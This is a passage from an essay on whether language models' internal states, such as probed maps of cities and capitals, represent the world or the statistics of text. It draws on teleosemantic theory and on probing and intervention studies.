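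The second circuit and the gender direction in Pythia-1b both satisfy independence, because D1 and D2 agree or disagree regardless of the output, and the gender direction exists whether or not anything uses it to select a verb. But both fail Shea's condition of causal sensitivity, since the circuit's output does not depend on D1, and a competent model's selection of "is" or "are" does not depend on the subject's gender. The experimenter therefore has to show that the network's own later layers respond to the relation without help from the map. The study of character counting in Claude 3.5 Haiku did this by examining the weights of the attention heads that compare the two counts. This requires detailed knowledge of the later processing, which is much harder to obtain than a high success rate on swaps.

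## What success means for a language model: fitting text or fitting the world

If a language model's internal states arrange cities as they lie on a map, those states match geography. They probably also match the statistics of text, because people write about neighbouring cities in similar words. Showing that later layers respond to distances on the model's map does not yet show whether the map must fit geography or the statistics of text for the model to succeed. This choice is harder than the one between months and musical notes, because geography influences what people write and so makes the text resemble the world.

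Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, found a map of this kind. Using the names of 39,585 places, they trained linear probes to read each place's latitude and longitude from the activations of Llama-2 models. On places the probes had not seen, their predictions accounted for 88% to 91% of the variation in the coordinates (an R² of 0.88 to 0.91). Other probes read the year in which a historical figure died, with an R² of 0.79 to 0.84. Gurnee and Tegmark took these results as evidence that the models had learned more than superficial statistics.

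### How much of the map is already in the words

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the test on the same places using static word vectors instead of a language model. These vectors are lists of numbers that record which words tend to occur near each other, and each word has the same vector wherever it appears. Averaging the vectors of the words in each place's name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Barenholtz also tried vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own vector, so places that share a name can have different vectors. The table compares the results on 5,984 test places. The last column gives the correlation between predicted and true latitude among places in the same country.

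| Source of the vectors | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error | Correlation within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 |

A word vector can indicate where a place is even if no text states it. For example, the names of eastern places have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the names of western places are closer to American universities such as "ucla" and "purdue".

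A high R² also doesn't require precise knowledge of where places are. Guessing the average position for each place's country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Llama-2 locates places more precisely than the static vectors do, but it could have gained this precision from richer associations between words. Barenholtz therefore concludes that decoding alone cannot distinguish a model of the world from a record of how people use words.

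Karkada and colleagues help explain why text contains a map. They calculated what word vectors would look like if the distance between two US states alone determined how often their names appear together. The strongest patterns in the calculated vectors varied gradually across the country, as they do in real word vectors and language models.

When Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from counts based on Wikipedia, the circle of months still appeared. Other words supplied the missing information, since a word like "ski" occurs with December more than with August. They argue that the time of year affects the frequency of many words at once, and suggest that location does the same. If so, the map implied by the text closely follows the map of the world, and a model that fits one will largely fit the other.

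Huh and colleagues (2024) reported that as models grow, they increasingly represent the same inputs as similar, even if some learn from text and others from images. They proposed that the models are converging on the structure of a single reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reply that this agreement doesn't establish what the models represent. They also report that much of the agreement disappeared when Gröger and colleagues corrected for the greater number of chance matches in larger models. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying the processes that use the models' internal states and the tasks they serve.

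### The octopus and the moved capital

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment to argue that a system with access only to text can't learn what the text is about. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages by telegraph. An octopus that is very good at statistics taps the underwater cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one speaker. Its replies may seem sensible, but it has never come across a coconut, so it has no way to connect the signal "coconut" with coconuts. Bender and Koller think language models trained only on text are in the same position.

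Williams notes that this argument is most persuasive if content requires some causal link to the world. A structural correspondence doesn't require one, so the octopus's internal states could correspond to the world without it. But a correspondence fixes content only if it helps to explain success, and all the octopus does is receive and send signals. We therefore still need to say what success would mean for such a system.

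When a model completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", we could say that it has stated a fact correctly or that it has produced the most likely next word. A model usually succeeds at both tasks or fails at both. Williams imagines an exception in which Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard the news and nobody retrains the model. "Warsaw" is now false but still the most likely next word, because people keep writing it. The model therefore succeeds if its task is to predict text, but fails if its task is to state facts.

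Williams chooses between these descriptions by applying Shea's idea of a task function and asking which outcomes the model's training has stabilised. A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word or part of a word in a huge collection of text. The training procedure compares each prediction with the word or part that comes next and adjusts the model to make that continuation more likely, even when the text is false. Pretraining therefore stabilises likely continuations, and it favours true ones only to the extent that people tend to write them.

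Many models then go through further training on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answers they prefer, and its scores guide changes to the model. Developers may ask the raters to judge how helpful, honest and harmless an answer is. If raters mark an answer down because it is false, its falsity helps to explain why the model stops giving such answers. Williams concludes that truth is then part of what counts as success, so after the capital moves, "Warsaw" is a failure for this model but not for one that has only been pretrained.

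### Why predicting text might require facts

A model with only pretraining may still represent more than text, because it might work out what people are likely to write by starting from the facts. Williams imagines a passage written in the style of someone bad at geography. The model could start from its record of the actual capitals and adjust its answer away from the truth. Or it could rely directly on which city names tend to go with which country names, without any record of capitals.

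Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give a reason to expect that a language model will in some cases track the state of the world. People can describe the same state in a vast number of ways, so tracking it can take fewer parameters than memorising the descriptions. Their main example is Othello-GPT, which learned from lists of moves alone and came to rely on an internal representation of the board. They limit the claim to domains where predicting text provides the right kind of learning signal, and acknowledge that ordinary language is much messier than a game with fixed rules.

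Othello is also an easier case than geography because text statistics offer no obvious alternative explanation. Counts of which moves tend to occur together are the same for every game, so they can't give the position in a particular one. For cities, Barenholtz's results show that simple counts already contain much of the map. But the Othello board follows entirely from the moves, so a sceptic could say that the model represents a complicated fact about the text it has just read, whereas nobody could work out where Warsaw is from the word "Warsaw".

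Shea's theory raises a further difficulty because it requires the match that fixes content to explain success directly. If success means predicting text, a match with geography seems to help only because geography matches what people write. A defender of world-directed content could reply that the facts led people to write as they did. If a model used one record of capitals to predict encyclopedias, quizzes and novels, we would need to mention the actual capitals to explain why that record worked for all of them. But this reply depends on the model having such a record, which only an experiment could show.

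### Adjusting the two matches separately

Williams proposes changing the geometry of one of the model's layers in two ways, one to make it fit the real relation between countries and capitals more closely, and the other to make it fit the statistics of their names more closely. If the model uses the match with the real relation, the first change should improve its performance more, and weakening that match should harm performance more than weakening the match with the name statistics.

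Success must mean whatever the model's training stabilised. A model that has only been pretrained improves when it gives a higher probability to likely continuations across a range of contexts. After training on human feedback, a model improves when it gives more answers that are true and appropriate. Because these standards differ, the experiment could favour different correspondences in the two kinds of model.

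The comparison is possible only where the two structures differ. "France" goes with "Paris" in both, so improving the match to one also improves the match to the other. Williams suggests using countries such as Australia and Nigeria, whose names probably occur more often with Sydney and Lagos than with their capitals, Canberra and Abuja. Suppose the model gets from its state for a country to its state for the capital by adding a vector, as Merullo and colleagues' results suggest. An experimenter could adjust the state for Australia so that adding the vector gave a result nearer to the state for Canberra, then adjust it so that the result was nearer to the state for Sydney, and compare how well the model predicted text about Australia in each case.

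The result would depend on which statistics the experimenter chose. Counts of nearby words may link Australia with Sydney, but counts of what follows "The capital of Australia is" should favour Canberra, the correct answer. With these more specific counts, the two changes would be the same. These counts would differ from the facts only where most writers were mistaken or out of date, as in the Polish example, and there pretraining rewards the writers' version. The experiment could therefore show that a model relies on more than a loose association between names, but it could not so easily show that the model relies on the facts rather than on everything people have written about them.

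### Moving cities on a model's map

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, ran part of such an experiment on GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model not trained on human feedback. They gave it sentences that named a place and ended "is located in the country of". At layer 12, they altered the activation for the name in 80 steps, so that the coordinates decoded by a probe moved either towards the true location or away from it. The remaining layers ran as usual.

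| Change in the model's performance | Moved towards the true location | Moved away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct country ranked first | up 0.18 percentage points | down 49.6 points |
| Correct country in the top five | up 0.35 points | down 69.8 points |
| Average score for the correct country | up 0.012 | down 9.25 |

The model almost never gave the right country after the moves away from the true location. Chen and colleagues suggest that the moves towards it helped so little because the model was already doing about as well as it could.

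The large drop may partly reflect damage from pushing the activation far outside its normal range. A comparison with random changes of the same size could reveal this, but Chen and colleagues report none for GPT-Neo's own predictions. They did try random noise in a different test, using a separate classifier trained to name the country from GPT-Neo's last layer. The noise made no difference to the classifier, while moving the activations away from the true location made it less accurate.

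The researchers also moved GPT-Neo's state for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and its scores for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change its answer. General damage would not explain this pattern. But the pattern is evidence only about the classifier, which the researchers added, and doesn't show how GPT-Neo chooses its next word.

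Williams gives two reasons why the study does not settle what GPT-Neo's map represents. First, GPT-Neo learned only to predict text, so its success should depend on whether an answer is likely, but Chen and colleagues measured whether it was true. Second, they varied only the map's match with real geography and did not test its match with the statistics of place names. The first objection is less serious because the true country is usually also the likely continuation of these sentences, so measuring probability would probably have given similar results. The second is more serious because, without testing the match with place-name statistics, we can't tell which match the model uses.

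The choice of question makes it especially hard to separate fitting text from fitting the world. When Barenholtz removed everything in the activations of Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B that could be linearly predicted from a place's country, R² for the coordinates fell to 0.01 or less. If GPT-Neo's map is similar, moving a city's coordinates also changes which country the model's activations indicate, and associations between words could supply that information. Such associations would be a less plausible explanation of the results if the model had to identify which of two towns in the same country was further north.

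A later study, *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), looked at how objects are arranged, using relations such as "left of" and "above". It found a three-dimensional part of the activation space that seemed to encode the objects' positions. Steering along its directions changed the model's answers as predicted in 74.3% of cases. This is evidence that the answers depend on that part of the space, but steering doesn't separate the effect of its fit with spatial layout from the effect of its fit with how people use these words.

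Neither study adjusted the two matches independently. Static vectors could allow this comparison, because they provide a definite text-based structure to fit a layer to. The Wikipedia vectors put half of the test places more than 2,400 km from their true positions, so this structure differs enough from real geography to make the comparison informative. Williams's article has since appeared in *Mind & Language*, and its abstract gives such comparisons more prominence than the preprint's did. It adds that attributing real-world content to these models requires carefully ruling out less ambitious readings.

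### Facts or people's beliefs about them

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that human feedback gives a model's states functions that involve the world. They imagine judges who compare pairs of answers and prefer the one with more truths and fewer falsehoods. Training then makes the preferred answers more likely, which selects internal states that help the model answer accurately. Those states acquire the function of carrying information about the facts. A model that sometimes invents things can still have such states, just as a frog's signal can have a function that it often fails to perform.

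Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that such a minor stage of training should determine whether a model has content, since pretraining is what makes the models so capable. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being capable and having content are separate, because simple organisms have states with content and a complex system could produce impressive results without any.

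Shea's theory supports this reply, since it allows a neural cycle to start representing a plant's life cycle without itself changing. A map of cities that formed during pretraining could likewise acquire the function of matching the world if human feedback trained the model to give true answers about geography. Feedback that concerned only something else, such as politeness, would not give the map that function.

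*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) argues that a model's states represent co-occurrence statistics after pretraining, and that further training, called fine-tuning, redirects them towards human beliefs as expressed in texts and ratings. It rejects the view that feedback directs these states towards the facts. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) raises the related worry that nothing guarantees the model's connection to the world will survive, because people can alter the texts and ratings however they like.

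Williams's example can be extended to separate these views. Suppose again that Poland has moved its capital while the texts still say "Warsaw". The successful answer depends on the standard and on what the raters know:

| What success consists in | If the raters have not heard about the move | If the raters have heard |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing existing texts | Warsaw | Warsaw |
| Agreeing with the raters' beliefs | Warsaw | Kraków |
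| Stating the facts | Kraków | Kraków |

The last two standards differ only when the raters are wrong. In that case, feedback rewards the answer they believe and penalises the true one. Because the procedure follows the raters' mistakes, their beliefs seem to explain the model's habits more directly than the facts do. Shea's theory favours the most direct explanation, so it somewhat supports the view that these states represent what people believe.

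This support is weaker if the raters don't rely on memory. If they check each answer against an up-to-date atlas, which answers they reward depends mostly on the facts and little on what they believed before. Some rewards need not involve anyone's beliefs. If an automatic test checks whether a model's program sorts a list correctly, the reward depends on what the program does. Human feedback may therefore give different contents to states that serve different tasks, even within one model.

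Coelho Mollo and Millière would also deny that learning through other people limits a model to representing those people's beliefs. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can still think about it because we learned about it from people better placed to know. They regard a language model as another learner to which knowledge is passed on in this way. On this view, the octopus could also have thoughts about coconuts if it had the right history of learning.

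The comparison with people is helpful but incomplete. A pupil who picks up a teacher's false belief about uranium is wrong about uranium, and hasn't merely learned what the teacher believes. A use theorist can explain this because the pupil may later act on the belief outside the classroom, where success no longer depends on the teacher's approval. A model's answers also have consequences outside training, as when a traveller relies on them. But those consequences can't help explain why the model answers as it does unless they affect how developers train it or whether they keep using it.

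Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think that giving a model images or a body would settle whether its internal states represent the world. They discuss CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions. Its inputs include photographs of real things, but its training rewards it only for matching them with the right captions. They doubt that this training gives its states the function of representing the things in the photographs. They think that function depends on what the training selects for, which camera input doesn't determine.

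They illustrate one consequence of relying on history with another thought experiment. One model goes through pretraining and then training on human feedback, while a second goes through pretraining alone and by coincidence ends up with exactly the same parameters. On their view, the states that gained their content from feedback in the first model have no such content in the second. Any intervention on activations would have the same effect in both models, so an experimenter could discover the difference only from their training records.
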